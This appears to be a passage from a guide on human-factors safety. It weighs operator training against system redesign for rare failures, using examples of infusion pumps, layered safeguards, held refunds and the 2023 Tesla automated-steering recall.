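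Some failures are too rare for regular practice to be worthwhile. Suppose a hospital expects one particular pump failure every ten years, and 500 nurses would each need an hour of practice a year to stay ready for it. They would practice for a total of 5,000 hours per failure. If practice raised the share of these failures they catch from 30% to 70%, each additional failure caught would require 12,500 hours of practice. Changing the pump might cost less and would not depend on nurses remembering their training. Practice may still be worthwhile if the same hour prepares nurses for several other failures.

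Redesign can take years, so the organisation may need to train people or restrict the system's use in the meantime. It should treat these measures as temporary and set a date for the redesign.

### Choosing a design change

| Design change | When it helps most | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer status display | Operators have time to act but don't notice the failure | The pump shows "NO DOSE LIMITS" across the screen in basic mode | Operators may stop noticing a message they see every day |
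| Independent second safeguard | Operators can't detect the failure or respond in time | Separate software compares the dose with the patient's record | Both safeguards may rely on the same wrong information |
| Slower or reversible action | Operators can recognise the harm but need more time | The mail-order company holds refunds to new bank accounts for two days | Delays can cause harm in urgent work |
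| Narrower use | Failures cluster under known conditions | The company blocks the agent from making bulk imports | Staff have to do the excluded work another way |

A second safeguard can achieve far more than training if it is independent of the first. If it misses one dangerous case in 100 and the first misses one in 10,000, both miss one in a million. If operators then catch 30% of the remaining cases, 7 in 10 million get past all three.

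Slowing an action works only if someone uses the extra time. A two-day hold on refunds gives staff a chance to phone the customer, but it does nothing if they automatically release every payment when the hold ends. If a patient needs a drug within minutes, the hospital would do better to add a second safeguard or require a specialist to give it.

A design change may not solve the problem either. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars over drivers' misuse of their automated steering, and sent the cars a software update. According to Kahn and colleagues, the update made warnings more prominent and could suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It came with no training, the written notes were optional, and drivers could ignore some of the safety features. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation that covered the update. An organisation should therefore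 repeat the unannounced test after a redesign, once operators have used the new version long enough to stop watching it closely.
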